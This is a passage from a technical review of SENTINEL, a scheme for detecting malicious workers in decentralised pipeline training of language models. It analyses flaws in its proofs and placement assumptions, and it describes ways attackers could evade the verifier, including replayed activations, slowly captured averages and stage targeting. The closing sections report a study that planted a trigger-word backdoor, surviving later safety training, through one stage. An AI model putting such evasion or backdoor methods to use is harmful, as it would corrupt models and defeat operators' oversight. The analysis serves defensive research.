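The factor $G_s$ describes how much a change in stage $s$'s activation can grow as it passes through the later stages. If each stage can multiply a change by 1.2, the fifteen stages after stage 1 can multiply it by about 15. A change made in an early stage can therefore grow more, and Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest giving early stages stricter thresholds.

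The last part of the proof shows what an error of this size does to training. Over $T$ steps, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{start}} - \mathcal{L}_{\min}}{T} + C\zeta^2 + D\sigma^2\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{start}}$ is the initial loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\min}$ a lower limit on the loss, $\sigma^2$ the ordinary noise from using small batches, and $\alpha$, $C$ and $D$ constants that depend on the training settings. The first term in the brackets vanishes as training continues, but the other two remain. In words, training approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, and a higher detection threshold allows it to stop further from truly flat.

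The theorem does not guarantee a good model, because a flat point can still have a high loss. If $\zeta$ is zero and there is no momentum, the bound matches the standard result for ordinary training. This match is a useful check on the last part of the proof, but not on the part about detection.

The theorem assumes a fixed threshold and plain momentum, while the experiments adjust the threshold at every step and use AdamW, an optimiser that also rescales each parameter's update. The analysis omits bans, false flags and replacement gradients. It also omits the combined effect of attackers at several stages, because the formula for $\zeta$ covers only one stage.

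The factor $G_s$ also looks too small. A change in an activation passes forward through every later stage to the loss, and the resulting change in the activation gradient passes back through the same stages. The stretching should therefore be applied twice, which raises the factor from 15 to about 240, before accounting for the curvature of the loss.

### Where the honest majority comes in

The theorem assumes that $\gamma_s < 1/2$, but nothing in its formulas breaks down at one half:

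| Malicious workers out of 8 | Maximum shift of the average | Claimed maximum gradient error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.125\,\varepsilon$ | $0.11\,G_s\tau/L$ |
| 3 | $0.375\,\varepsilon$ | $0.27\,G_s\tau/L$ |
| 4 | $0.5\,\varepsilon$ | $0.33\,G_s\tau/L$ |
| 5 | $0.625\,\varepsilon$ | $0.38\,G_s\tau/L$ |
| 8 | $\varepsilon$ | $0.5\,G_s\tau/L$ |

The claimed error rises by 22% when the number of attackers goes from three to four, and it is still finite with eight. The proof therefore doesn't justify setting the limit at one half.

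The check needs an honest majority because it compares each worker's signal with a running average, which attackers can shift. Suppose that each signal is a single number, honest workers always send 0, and attackers have worked up to sending 8. They have to do this gradually because the average starts at 0 and the node would flag a sudden jump. With three attackers out of eight workers, the average settles at 3, so the attackers stand out at distance 5 while the honest workers are at distance 3. With four attackers, the average is 4 and everyone is at distance 4. With five, the average is 5, and the honest workers become the outliers at distance 5 while the attackers are at distance 3.

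SENTINEL also relies on an honest majority when it cancels flags. If more than half the workers at a stage are flagged, some of them must be honest, so the cause is probably a natural change in the signals, and SENTINEL cancels all the flags at that stage.

Parts of the test need more than a bare honest majority, however. The median distance $q_2$ stays within the honest range as long as more than half of the recorded distances are honest, but the quartiles are easier to move. If three of the eight workers are malicious and their distances are always the largest that still pass, they supply the top 37.5% of the record, which includes $q_3$. They can then widen the interquartile range, which widens the range of distances the node accepts. The node lowers $k$ when too few distances fall outside the range, which may counteract this, but the theorem assumes a fixed threshold and so accounts for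 neither effect. To keep attackers from controlling either quartile, honest workers have to supply more than three quarters of the recorded distances.

The SWARM version has a further weakness because each trainer node updates its own running averages with one signal at a time, instead of the mean of eight. If three of eight equally fast workers are malicious and still undetected, chance determines how many of a trainer's recent signals came from them. With $\beta = 0.9$, the malicious share of the average's weight has a mean of 37.5% and a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. It exceeds one half roughly 13% of the time, even though the stage always has an honest majority. The limit of $\gamma_s\varepsilon$ on the shift therefore holds only on average.

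### The gap in the evasion bound

The theorem's most serious problem is its use of the Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the measured distance can change when the signal changes. This proves that small perturbations escape detection, but the theorem needs the converse, that every perturbation which escapes detection is small, which doesn't follow from the condition.

The condition sets only an upper limit, so if it holds for some $L$, it also holds for $10L$. Using $10L$ in the formula makes the calculated largest undetected perturbation ten times smaller, although the detector and the attackers are the same. A broken detector that always reports zero satisfies the condition for every positive $L$, so the formula could give a largest undetected perturbation as small as one likes, even though the detector lets everything through.

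The formula also gets the effect of $\gamma_s$ backwards. In the example with single numbers, the attackers pull the average towards themselves, and each ends up at distance $(1-\gamma_s)\varepsilon$ from it, so more attackers means more room for each one, whereas the formula gives each one less. With $\tau = 1$, $L = 1$ and three attackers out of eight, the formula gives a maximum perturbation of 0.73, but the attackers can reach 1.6.

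To repair the argument, one would need a lower bound on the detector's sensitivity: some $\ell > 0$ such that every perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes the measured distance by at least $\ell\varepsilon$. Leaving aside the natural variation in honest signals, an undetected perturbation would then satisfy

$$\varepsilon \leq \frac{\tau}{\ell - L\gamma_s}$$

as long as $\gamma_s < \ell/L$. In the single-number example, $\ell$ and $L$ are both 1, and this formula gives the correct answer of 1.6. It also produces a limit on the malicious fraction, as a theorem about an honest majority should, but the limit depends on the detector and need not be one half.

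Dolatabadi and colleagues give no such lower bound, and their four measures can't have one that holds for every perturbation. In the invented example, adding 0.8 to every component is a perturbation of length 1.6, but it leaves the mean absolute difference unchanged. Leaving every measure unchanged is harder when there are more of them, but the activation for one text in the main experiments has about a million components. Four numbers can't identify it uniquely, so some different signals will always score the same on all four.

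Those signals can be very different. Under SWARM, a worker handles about sixteen batches between parameter updates. For each new batch, it could return the activation it correctly computed for an earlier one. Because the parameters haven't changed, this activation looks like any other honest signal from that stage, and the four measures should flag it no more often than they flag honest workers. But it differs from the correct activation as much as the activations of two unrelated texts differ from each other. The later stages then learn to predict the words of one text from the content of another, and the worker avoids most of its computation.

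Dolatabadi and colleagues did catch workers that returned activations from 100 steps earlier, probably because the model had changed since then. A separate check for repeated signals could catch the simplest version of the newer trick, but SENTINEL doesn't include one.

In the published experiments, attacks that escaped detection did much less damage than the worst attacks did without verification. The theorem doesn't show that the same is true of attacks nobody has tried.

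### Pluralis's later training runs

Pluralis Research runs public training networks of the kind SENTINEL is meant to protect. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes Node-0, which trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs in 2025, before SENTINEL appeared. Node-0's only verification was a weak check on the integrity of participants' code. Snewin listed stage-level verification as something to add later.

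Honest workers in that run also varied more than SENTINEL's test assumes. New workers could join with parameters up to five rounds out of date, and some replicas averaged their gradients with only 10% of their peers. Honest replicas of the same stage could therefore have different parameters. A verifier node would have to either accept a wider range of signals, which would make it easier for attackers to avoid detection, or flag more honest workers.

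Node-0's developers first used a running average to decide when a gradient was too large, but Snewin reports that the average took a long time to readjust after a sudden jump, which made training worse. SENTINEL keeps flagged signals out of its averages, so the jumps it detects should affect it less.

Pluralis has since changed the part of the network where SENTINEL would run. *What is Agora?* reports a September 2026 test in which Pluralis' current system, Agora, sent batches directly between workers instead of through centralised trainer nodes. Pluralis doesn't list SENTINEL among the research on which Agora is built. Agora may have other checks, but the published version of SENTINEL would need its verifier nodes placed elsewhere in the network.

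The scheme would also have to work when Agora's replicas exchange only some of their parameters at a time, without waiting for each other. Dolatabadi and colleagues left this kind of asynchronous training to future work because it may cause honest workers' signals to shift at different times.

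## If attackers are a minority overall, are they a minority in every stage?

An organiser has, at best, a rough idea of how many workers in the network are malicious, and it can't see what fraction of each stage they make up. If it assigns workers to stages at random, some stages will get more attackers than others by chance. In a stage with eight workers, a few extra attackers are enough to make up half. A single stage without an honest majority can affect the whole run, because every batch passes through every stage.

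Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a lemma about how many malicious workers a network can contain before they are likely to form a majority in some stage. The arithmetic is sound, but the lemma gives no guarantee for a network the size of the one in their main experiment. It also relies on workers being assigned to stages at random, which SWARM does not do.

### The honest-majority lemma

Suppose there are $p$ stages with $d$ workers each, and $b$ of the $dp$ workers are malicious. Let $\epsilon$ be the risk the organiser will accept that at least one stage lacks an honest majority. If the organiser places workers at random, the lemma guarantees that the risk is no more than $\epsilon$ as long as

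$$b \leq \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

The first term is half of all the workers. The second is a safety margin for bad luck in the placement.

The proof treats each worker as malicious with probability $q = b/(dp)$, independently of the others. The number of malicious workers at a stage then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $d$ tosses of a biased coin, and its mean is $qd$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such a count strays far from its mean: the chance that it exceeds the mean by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2t^2/d}$. A stage loses its honest majority when the count reaches $d/2$, which is $d(\frac{1}{2} - q)$ above the mean, so

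$$\Pr\left(|B_s| \geq \frac{d}{2}\right) \leq e^{-2d\left(\frac{1}{2}-q\right)^2}$$

The next step is a *union bound*, which uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. With $p$ stages, the total risk is therefore at most $p$ times the bound for one stage. Requiring this to be no more than $\epsilon$ and solving for $q$ gives

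$$q \leq \frac{1}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(p/\epsilon)}{2d}}$$

Multiplying both sides by $dp$ produces the lemma.

For the main grid of 16 stages with 8 workers each, and an accepted risk of 5%, the formula limits the number of malicious workers to $64 - 76.9$, or about −13. Because this limit is negative, the lemma guarantees nothing here. The bound is too loose to show that the risk is below 5% even with no attackers, when the real risk is zero. Hoeffding's inequality still gives a risk of up to $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, for each stage, and the union bound adds these up to 29%.

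An exact binomial calculation is more generous. The table compares the two for 16 stages:

| Workers per stage | Accepted risk | Limit from the lemma | Limit from the exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | None | 11 of 128 (9%) |
| 16 | 5% | 19 of 256 (7%) | 45 of 256 (18%) |
| 100 | 1% | 492 of 1,600 (31%) | About 540 of 1,600 (34%) |

So the lemma is very pessimistic for small stages and reasonably accurate for large ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the tolerable share of malicious workers approaches one half as the number of replicas grows, but it does so slowly. If 40% of workers are malicious, the lemma requires 289 workers per stage, or 4,624 in total, to limit the risk that any of the 16 stages lacks an honest majority to 5%.

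The number of stages appears inside a logarithm, so adding stages of the same size only slightly reduces the share of malicious workers the lemma allows. Dividing a fixed group of workers among more stages reduces it further, because every stage gets smaller. If the same 128 workers served 4 stages of 32, the lemma would allow 30 of them to be malicious. But each worker would then have to hold four layers instead of one, which needs roughly four times the memory and would exclude some of the consumer hardware that decentralised training is meant to use.

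### The risk with eight workers per stage

The lemma is stated for a total number $b$ of malicious workers, but its proof makes each worker malicious independently, so the total varies. *Carnot* (2023), which describes an agreement protocol for blockchains, covers both models. If the total is fixed, the number of malicious members in a randomly drawn group follows a *hypergeometric* distribution, as in drawing cards from a deck without putting them back. If the total is a binomial random number, the numbers of malicious members in the groups are independent and binomial.

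Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement, and the union bound doesn't require the stages to be independent, so the lemma is valid in both models. The exact risks differ somewhat:

| Malicious share | Risk for one given stage | Risk for any of 16 stages | Same, with a fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 8% | 6% (13 workers) |
| 25% | 11% | 86% | 91% (32 workers) |
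| 37.5% | 35% | 99.9% | Almost 100% (48 workers) |

Even when only a quarter of the workers are malicious, at least one stage will probably have no honest majority. In the last row, the 48 malicious workers average exactly three per stage, so the assumption of an honest majority in each stage holds only if every stage gets exactly three. Random placement would produce this even split about once in 46 million attempts. Several SENTINEL experiments fixed an even split in advance for the stages open to attackers.

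Keeping one trusted worker at every stage, as Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest, helps a little. Attackers then need four of the seven public places in a stage. The risk across 16 stages falls from 8% to 4% when a tenth of the public workers are malicious, and from 86% to 69% when a quarter are. In their example with 40 stages and 280 public workers, the risks at those same proportions are about 10% and 95%.

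Adding robust aggregation within each stage can tighten the limit on attackers per stage. If 10% of all workers are malicious, there is a 46% chance that at least one stage has more than the two attackers allowed by Krum's original guarantee, and a 96% chance that at least one has more than the single attacker Bulyan allows. A network can therefore satisfy SENTINEL's assumption in every stage and still violate the condition of the aggregation rule meant to protect against attacks that SENTINEL misses.

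### How SWARM places its workers

All of these calculations assume random placement. Dolatabadi and colleagues write that random assignment is the usual practice, and their overview of SWARM has each worker receiving a random stage. In the original SWARM paper, however, Ryabinin and colleagues place workers according to load, measured by the number of requests queuing at each stage. The rule that moves workers from the least busy stage to the busiest also determines where a newcomer goes. The randomness in SWARM is in the route each batch takes, which has no effect on which stage a worker serves.

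Ryabinin and colleagues had good reason to do this. They simulated a four-stage pipeline using 32 hours of records from their own training run, in which rented machines kept appearing and disappearing. Without rebalancing, throughput averaged 82.7% of the best possible and had dropped to 45.4% by the last hour. Rebalancing every 300 seconds raised these figures to 95.8% and 88.9%. They chose stages at random in this simulation only to decide where a departing worker had been serving.

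An attacker can predict where a rule based on load will send new workers. When several honest workers leave a stage, its queue grows and the rule directs newcomers there. An attacker with four machines ready could wait for a stage to lose four of its eight workers and then join with all four, without breaking any rule. Attackers already at a stage might also get more attackers sent there by working slowly, since this lengthens the queue, but they can't control who else arrives in the meantime.

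An attacker who alters the software may not even need to be this patient, because the workers themselves measure the queues and switch stages. Ryabinin and colleagues designed the switching rule for cooperative participants, so a malicious worker could probably ignore it and register in the shared directory at any stage it chose.

### The price of one stage

An attacker who can choose a stage needs four of its eight places, or about 3% of the network's 128 workers. With random placement, by the exact calculation, the risk is only 5% even when attackers make up 9% of workers. If honest workers already fill all eight places and the network accepts extra ones, the attacker has to add eight machines, which is still only 6% of the enlarged network.

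With $p$ stages of equal size, half of one stage is $1/(2p)$ of the network. This share does not depend on the number of replicas, so adding replicas protects against unlucky random placement but does not raise the share a targeted attacker needs. With 16 stages of 100 workers each, random placement can cope with roughly a third of the network being malicious, but 50 attackers who all choose the same stage are still only about 3% of the network. They do have to supply 50 machines instead of four. Adding stages lowers the share further, to 1.25% with 40 stages.

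Random placement protects the network only if attackers can't keep rejoining until they get the stage they want. Suppose every stage has room and workers can leave and rejoin freely. The first malicious worker joins and stays wherever it lands. Each of the other three leaves and rejoins until it lands in the same stage, which takes 16 attempts on average. The attacker needs about 49 joins to put four workers in one stage, and no single placement looks suspicious. The defence therefore also depends on making new identities expensive or slow to get.

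An attacker may not need half the workers in a stage. The malicious fraction $\gamma_s$ is a fraction of workers, but SWARM's trainer nodes distribute batches according to speed. If three malicious workers are each twice as fast as the five honest ones, they handle 6 of every 11 batches, or 55%. In the SWARM version of SENTINEL, these three would supply more than half of what goes into the running averages, as long as their signals pass the checks. A worker can also be fast by skipping the computation and returning a ready-made signal, and the trainer nodes will then send it more batches. For such a network to be safe, honest workers would have to handle most of the batches in each stage as well as outnumber the malicious ones.

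### Reassigning workers many times

The lemma covers one random placement, but a training run may last for weeks while workers come and go. Suppose that 10% of workers are malicious and the organiser reshuffles all 16 stages every day for four weeks. Each new placement has an 8% chance of leaving some stage without an honest majority. The chance that this happens at least once in 28 days is

$$1 - (1 - 0.077)^{28} \approx 0.90$$

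On average, the run spends about two days in that condition. Keeping a single placement for the whole run would give the same average, but with a small chance of being exposed for all four weeks. Reshuffling makes that long exposure much less likely but a short one nearly certain. This may be worse for a model in training, because attackers can do a lot of harm in a day, and the harm can outlast their majority unless the organiser goes back to an earlier copy of the model.

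Reshuffling breaks up a stage that attackers have deliberately filled. It also makes it less useful to bribe or hack particular workers after seeing which stage they are in. An organiser who worries more about targeting than about bad luck could reasonably accept the extra draws.

The organiser can also offset the risk of repeated draws by making the stages larger. By the union bound, the total risk over 28 placements stays within 5% if the risk of each is at most 0.18%. If a quarter of the workers are malicious, the lemma then requires 73 workers per stage, compared with 47 for a single placement. SWARM's 300-second interval occurs 8,064 times in four weeks, and a fresh random placement each time would require 119 workers per stage. SWARM changes much less than that at each interval, so consecutive arrangements are mostly the same. The union bound still applies to overlapping arrangements,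 as long as each one is random, but it overstates the risk. Frequent reassignment is practical for a network with a hundred workers per stage, but far too risky for one with eight.

### The same problem in blockchains

Blockchain designers have faced this problem for longer. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers, called nodes, maintain together. To process more transactions, some blockchains use *sharding*, which divides the nodes into groups, called shards or committees, that each handle part of the work. Each group then needs its own honest majority, as each stage of a pipeline does.

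The calculations are nearly identical, though designers of sharded blockchains usually compute the tail of the distribution directly instead of using Hoeffding's inequality. According to the survey *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (2021), OmniLedger uses the binomial distribution, which treats the nodes as coming from an infinite pool. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) uses the hypergeometric distribution for a network of 4,000 nodes, of which 1,333 are malicious. A committee of 240 loses its honest majority with a probability below $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$, and a union bound over fewer than 20 committees gives a probability of at most $6 \times 10^{-7}$ that any of them does.

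The committees are much larger than SENTINEL's stages, and the accepted risks are far smaller than 5%. In *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018), a quarter of the nodes are malicious and the accepted risk for one committee is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. To meet that limit, a committee needs 80 nodes if it can withstand any malicious minority, and more than 600 if its protocol fails once a third of its members are malicious.

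Most of that difference follows from the lemma's formula, in which the required group size grows with the inverse square of the gap between the malicious share of the whole network and the share a group can withstand. If 25% of the network is malicious, the gap is 25 percentage points for a group that can withstand 50%, but only about 8 for one that can withstand 33%. The second gap is about a third of the first, so the group has to be about nine times larger. For the same reason, a pipeline using a stricter aggregation rule would need far more replicas.

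*A p/2 Adversary Power Resistant Blockchain Sharding Approach* (2020) calculates that the failure probability is very high when half of all nodes are malicious, and gives this as the main reason why most sharding designs accept at most one third overall and use only a few shards. The margin between a third and a half allows for chance putting a larger share of malicious nodes in some shards than in the whole network. SENTINEL's assumption sets the limit at one half for each stage, so the limit for the whole network has to be noticeably lower, as Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge in the lemma.

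Some designs also account for changes over time. *A Generic Sharding Scheme for Blockchain Protocols* (2019) considers a system in which a quarter of participants are malicious, and bounds the chance that any shard becomes at least one-third malicious at any moment while the system runs. It concludes that up to 10,000 shards are safe if each has at least 15,000 participants on average. *An n/2 Byzantine node tolerate Blockchain Sharding approach* (2020) reports that committees in RapidChain agree on a new size at intervals, such as once a week, because the failure probability depends on the total number of nodes, which can change.

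### Making placement unpredictable

Random placement needs a source of randomness that attackers can neither predict nor control. *A p/2 Adversary Power Resistant Blockchain Sharding Approach* lists distributing participants in a decentralised and unpredictable way as the first security problem of sharding.

In *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding*, the system numbers the nodes, shuffles them using a random number, and forms committees from the shuffled order. Applied to the main SENTINEL grid, the first eight workers in the shuffled order would serve stage 1, the next eight stage 2, and so on. If attackers know the random number before they register, they can work out which node numbers lead to the same stage and try to get those. The network therefore has to close registration before anyone can learn the random number.

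Other systems repeat the random assignment. *Sharding-Based Proof-of-Stake Blockchain Protocols* (2021) describes designs in which a central *beacon chain*, a separate blockchain with its own committee, assigns nodes to shards at random. In one of them, Incognito, the beacon chain reshuffles the committees whenever it generates a new random number. The beacon committee also verifies the shards' blocks, so an attacker who controls at least two thirds of a shard's committee still can't get a false block accepted without also controlling at least two thirds of the beacon committee.

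An organiser of decentralised training could copy the shuffle quite easily. It already runs the trainer nodes in SENTINEL, so it could also assign the stages. That would make the lemma's premise true, but it would require trusting the organiser with one more job. The loss of speed is harder to avoid. Each worker that changes stage has to download the new stage's parameters and training state before it can contribute, and a random draw may put too many slow machines in one stage and hold up the pipeline.

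A compromise between random placement and load balancing might keep most of the speed, but the binomial and hypergeometric formulas would no longer strictly apply. *Dynamically Sharded Ledgers on a Distributed Hash Table* (2024) deals with a similar problem, because its shards are not simple random samples of the nodes. It simulates its sharding method with shard sizes from 11 to 101, counts how often at least one shard is compromised, and compares the result with the hypergeometric estimate. A similar simulation would work for SWARM's placement rule if it included attackers who time their arrival.

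## What happens when attackers hold most of a stage?

SENTINEL's rule for cancelling flags matters most when there are many attackers. If a verifier node flags more than half of a stage's remaining workers in one step, it treats this as a natural change in the signals and clears the flags. It doesn't mark the batches as tainted, and it includes all the signals in the running average so that the average can follow the change.

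The honest-majority assumption partly justifies this rule. At most three of the eight workers are malicious, so if the node flags five, at least two of them are honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues add that an attack by more than half of a stage would violate the assumption anyway, and that the node couldn't distinguish it from a legitimate change. But up to three of the five flagged workers may be malicious, and clearing all five would then let the attackers' signals through.

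### Three attackers and two mistakes

Suppose three attackers at stage 5 send false activations in the same step, and the node flags them but also wrongly flags two of the five honest workers. Because it has flagged five of the eight workers, the node clears all five flags, even though most workers at the stage are honest.

This would rarely happen if honest workers were falsely flagged independently of each other. At the rate the main experiments aimed for with activation gradients, an honest worker has at most a 0.4% chance of being falsely flagged in each step, so two or more of the five would be falsely flagged together about once in 6,300 steps. The attackers also couldn't wait for such a moment, because they don't see the flags.

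False flags can come in groups. A change in the data can affect every replica at once, and an error too small to notice at one stage can grow until it crosses the threshold at the next. In a fixed grid, two attackers at stage 4 could send slightly false activations to two honest workers at stage 5, whose own outputs might then look abnormal. If three attackers at stage 5 act in the same step, the node reaches five flags. The attackers must coordinate between stages, but both stages still have honest majorities.

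One published result suggests that false flags can be very widespread. In an experiment with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, three of the eight workers at each stage open to attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that the verifier nodes flagged every attacker, but that only 37.5% of the workers they flagged were malicious. Attackers made up the same share of the workers at each of those stages, so the nodes may well have flagged everyone there. The final loss was 3.774, compared with 3.723 without an attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues had done little tuning for this model and acknowledge that it needs fewer false positives.

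### Five attackers out of eight

When most of a stage's workers are malicious, the rule can protect them even if no honest worker is flagged by chance. In the earlier invented example, the signal had four components, the running average was (2, −2, 1, −1), and the node accepted distances between 0.7 and 1.3. A worker that sends zeros is at distance 1.5, so the node flags it. If four of the eight workers send zeros, they are exactly half of the stage, which is not enough to trigger the rule, so their flags stand and the node bans each of them at its fifth flag.

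If five workers send zeros, the node clears their flags and includes the zeros in the running average. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.9, the threshold stays fixed, and the three honest workers' signals still average (2, −2, 1, −1). The running average then shrinks towards zero:

| Step | Distance of the zeros from the average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | Flagged, then cleared |
| 2 | 1.41 | Flagged, then cleared |
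| 3 | 1.32 | Flagged, then cleared |
| 4 | 1.25 | Passes |

From the fourth step on, the node accepts the zeros as normal. Each attacker has at most three violations, and a ban takes five. With one fewer attacker, the same behaviour would have got them all banned.

### Violations and bans that remain

Dolatabadi and colleagues write that after a natural change, training continues without any measures against malicious workers. Their pseudo-code is slightly different. It goes through the workers one by one, recording violations and imposing any bans that are due, before it counts the flags and clears them if they exceed half. Clearing the flags does not reverse the violations or the bans.

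Honest workers can therefore be banned because of a change that the node has correctly classified as natural. The running average closes only a tenth of the gap at each step, so about two thirds of the original gap remains at the fifth step. In a simplified version where each signal is a single number, if all the signals jump by more than about 1.5 times the permitted distance and stay there, every worker at the stage gets five flags and is banned.

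The order of these operations also changes what counts as half. The pseudo-code removes newly banned workers before it calculates half of the remaining ones. Suppose three attackers send such extreme values that the node bans them immediately. Five workers remain, half of five is 2.5, and three flags exceed that, so the node clears them. More generally, if the node flags and bans $k$ of $n$ workers in one step, it clears the flags when

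$$k > \frac{n-k}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad k > \frac{n}{3}$$

The limit has fallen from a half to a third, which is within the share of attackers that SENTINEL is supposed to withstand. The node has banned the three attackers, but their last signals now enter the running average with a combined weight of 3.75%. A malicious worker can send any values, including ones large enough to move the average far from the honest signals. The node would then flag the five honest workers at every step until the average recovered, and ban them if that took too long.

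The description in words and the pseudo-code lead to different outcomes in these cases:

| Event at a stage with eight workers | Following the description | Following the pseudo-code |
|---|---|---|
| A natural change makes all eight look abnormal for five steps | No penalties | The node bans all eight |
| Three attackers send extreme values in one step | The node bans them and keeps their signals out of the average | The node bans them but includes their signals in the average |
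| Five attackers send obviously false signals for five steps | No penalties | The node bans the attackers, and perhaps honest workers later |

Calculating the half before applying the bans would solve the problem in the second row. In the other two rows, reversing the violations would protect honest workers during a natural change but also let five obvious attackers stay. The software used in the experiments may not follow the pseudo-code exactly, and none of the published experiments was designed to test these cases.

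Wrongful bans can also eliminate the honest majority. If the node bans two honest workers while three attackers behave normally, the attackers make up half of the remaining six workers.

### A captured average

Attackers can avoid flags altogether by moving the running average slowly. In the earlier single-number example, honest workers sent 0 and five attackers had gradually raised their values to 8, which pulled the average to 5. The honest workers were then further from the average than the attackers were.

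The node then flags the three honest workers and doesn't clear the flags, because three is less than half of eight. It leaves their signals out of the average, which now includes only the attackers' signals and moves from 5 towards 8. The honest workers look more abnormal at every step until the node bans them, leaving only the five attackers.

Attackers don't need to move very far to put honest workers at the permitted distance from the average. If the attackers move slowly enough for the average to keep up, it stays five eighths of the way from the honest workers to the attackers. The honest workers reach the permitted distance when the attackers have moved 1.6 times that distance, and the attackers are then only 0.6 times the permitted distance from the average.

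Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attackers who kept their own copy of the running average and used it to send plausible signals that drifted towards a chosen target. Without verification, this raised the final loss to about 7.78. With two malicious workers out of eight at each stage, SENTINEL caught all of them, and the loss stayed at about 3.8. They attribute this to the honest majority, because the attackers' signals made up only part of the true average. If they are right, the defence would weaken as the attackers' share grew. In another experiment, four of the eight workers were malicious, but only one attacked at a time, so the verifier nodes never received false signals from half a stage at once.

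### How SWARM spreads the error

SWARM's random routing exposes every worker at the next stage to an undetected attacker. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that trainers could therefore accuse all the honest workers at a stage.

This could happen quickly with the settings of their SWARM experiment. Suppose one attacker at stage 4 corrupts all of its roughly sixteen batches between parameter updates, and the corruption goes unnoticed at stage 4 but always makes the output of stage 5 look abnormal. The trainers spread these batches over the eight workers at stage 5, about two each. Because the trainers record violations in a shared directory, reports from different trainers add up, and each worker at stage 5 collects about two violations per update. All eight would reach five violations during the third update. In the fixed grid, the same attacker could cause false flags for only one worker at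 stage 5.

The over-half rule may not help here, because it needs signals from several replicas in the same step, and a trainer interacts with only one worker per stage for each batch. The published pseudo-code for the SWARM version does not include this rule.

The error can also enter the trainers' running averages, since each of the 32 trainers will soon encounter any given attacker. If eight equally fast workers share a stage, a trainer has a $(7/8)^{50}$, or about 0.1%, chance of avoiding a particular worker for 50 batches. Each trainer handles 50 batches in twelve or thirteen updates, and by then there is a 96% chance that all 32 have received a signal from that attacker.

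Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that a single undetected worker could corrupt every trainer's average badly enough to make all the honest workers look malicious. This seems unlikely with only one attacker, which supplies about an eighth of each average and has to stay within the threshold to remain undetected. It seems much more plausible if attackers supply most of the signals at the stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the trainers' measured averages stayed close to each other, which helps the trainers reach consistent verdicts. However, if the same attackers shift all the averages in the same direction, the trainers will consistently reach the wrong verdicts. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave this problem to future work and say that it makes carefully set thresholds especially important.

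### Disruption by a captured stage

An attacker can sometimes take over a stage by controlling a single machine. Lu and colleagues observe that most people who start a training run can afford only one pipeline. Each stage then has only one worker.

Lu and colleagues (2023, published 2024) studied an attack in which the attacker takes over a randomly chosen stage in some of the training steps, at a rate fixed in advance. The stage then sends false values forwards or backwards. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes these values as activations with their signs reversed and noise in place of activation gradients. Lu and colleagues found that the attack could seriously impede training and damage the model's performance.

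Dolatabadi and colleagues later measured the effects of two very similar manipulations separately, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. At each stage open to attackers, two of the eight workers were malicious, and only a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. Without verification, reversing the signs of activations raised the final loss from 3.82 to 4.11. Replacing activation gradients with random values raised it to 9.60, so the model had lost most of what it had learned. A model that gives equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 word pieces in Llama 3's vocabulary has a loss of 11.76. Dolatabadi and colleagues recorded the same loss when workers replaced their activations with zeros.

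An organiser would notice damage on this scale in a graph of the loss. Without a clean run for comparison, though, they might not notice a weaker attack, such as adding noise to activations, which raised the loss by 0.07. Ersoy and colleagues point out that a high loss reveals an attack but doesn't necessarily identify the attacker. The organiser can restore an earlier copy of the model, but the damage will start again if the attacker still holds the stage.

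Lu and colleagues therefore want to detect tampering at each stage by repeating the computation on other machines, and then to recover quickly. The simplest way to recover is to restart the training step, but they consider this wasteful because it discards the work of all the other stages and leaves machines idle.

### A hidden behaviour from one stage

Ersoy and colleagues, two of whom work at the decentralised-training company Gensyn, studied an attacker who wants the training to succeed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a language model with a billion parameters, on conversations about finance. They divided its sixteen layers into four stages with one worker each, and the attacker controlled the second stage. The attacker couldn't read the model's input or output text and could change only the parameters of its four layers.

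The attacker wanted to plant a backdoor that would make the model answer dangerous requests, such as for instructions on making malware, whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. Ersoy and colleagues tested the finished model on harmful prompts held out of training, and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to judge whether each answer was safe. The model gave unsafe answers to 94% of the prompts when they included the trigger word, and otherwise behaved much like a model trained without an attack.

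Even without an attacker, fine-tuning on the finance data weakened the model's safety, and the model gave unsafe answers to 20% of the harmful prompts. The backdoor therefore added about 74 percentage points to that rate.

The validation loss, measured on text held out from training, was hardly affected, partly because the attacker introduced the change gradually. An organiser watching the loss would have seen a model learning finance normally. When Ersoy and colleagues made the whole change at the start, the loss rose sharply, so monitoring it can still catch a careless attacker.

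They also tried to remove the backdoors by training the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. After 500 steps of this safety training, the gradual backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the harmful prompts, while the backdoor that the attacker had inserted all at once was gone. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* warns that a backdoor can be difficult to remove without knowing its trigger, and that checks based on how well the model is learning may provide no security. The researchers plan to investigate countermeasures.

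These results come from one small model and one fine-tuning dataset. Ersoy and colleagues write that the attack works whatever data the model is learning from. That is plausible, because the attacker prepared the backdoor without the finance data, but they didn't test other subjects. The attacker also knew the original model and which layers it would receive. Ersoy and colleagues argue that decentralised fine-tuning has to use models whose parameters participants can see, and that an attacker who doesn't know its stage could, with extra work, prepare for each possible one. Training a new model from scratch, as in the SENTINEL experiments, would be harder to attack this way because the attacker would have no finished model to prepare with.

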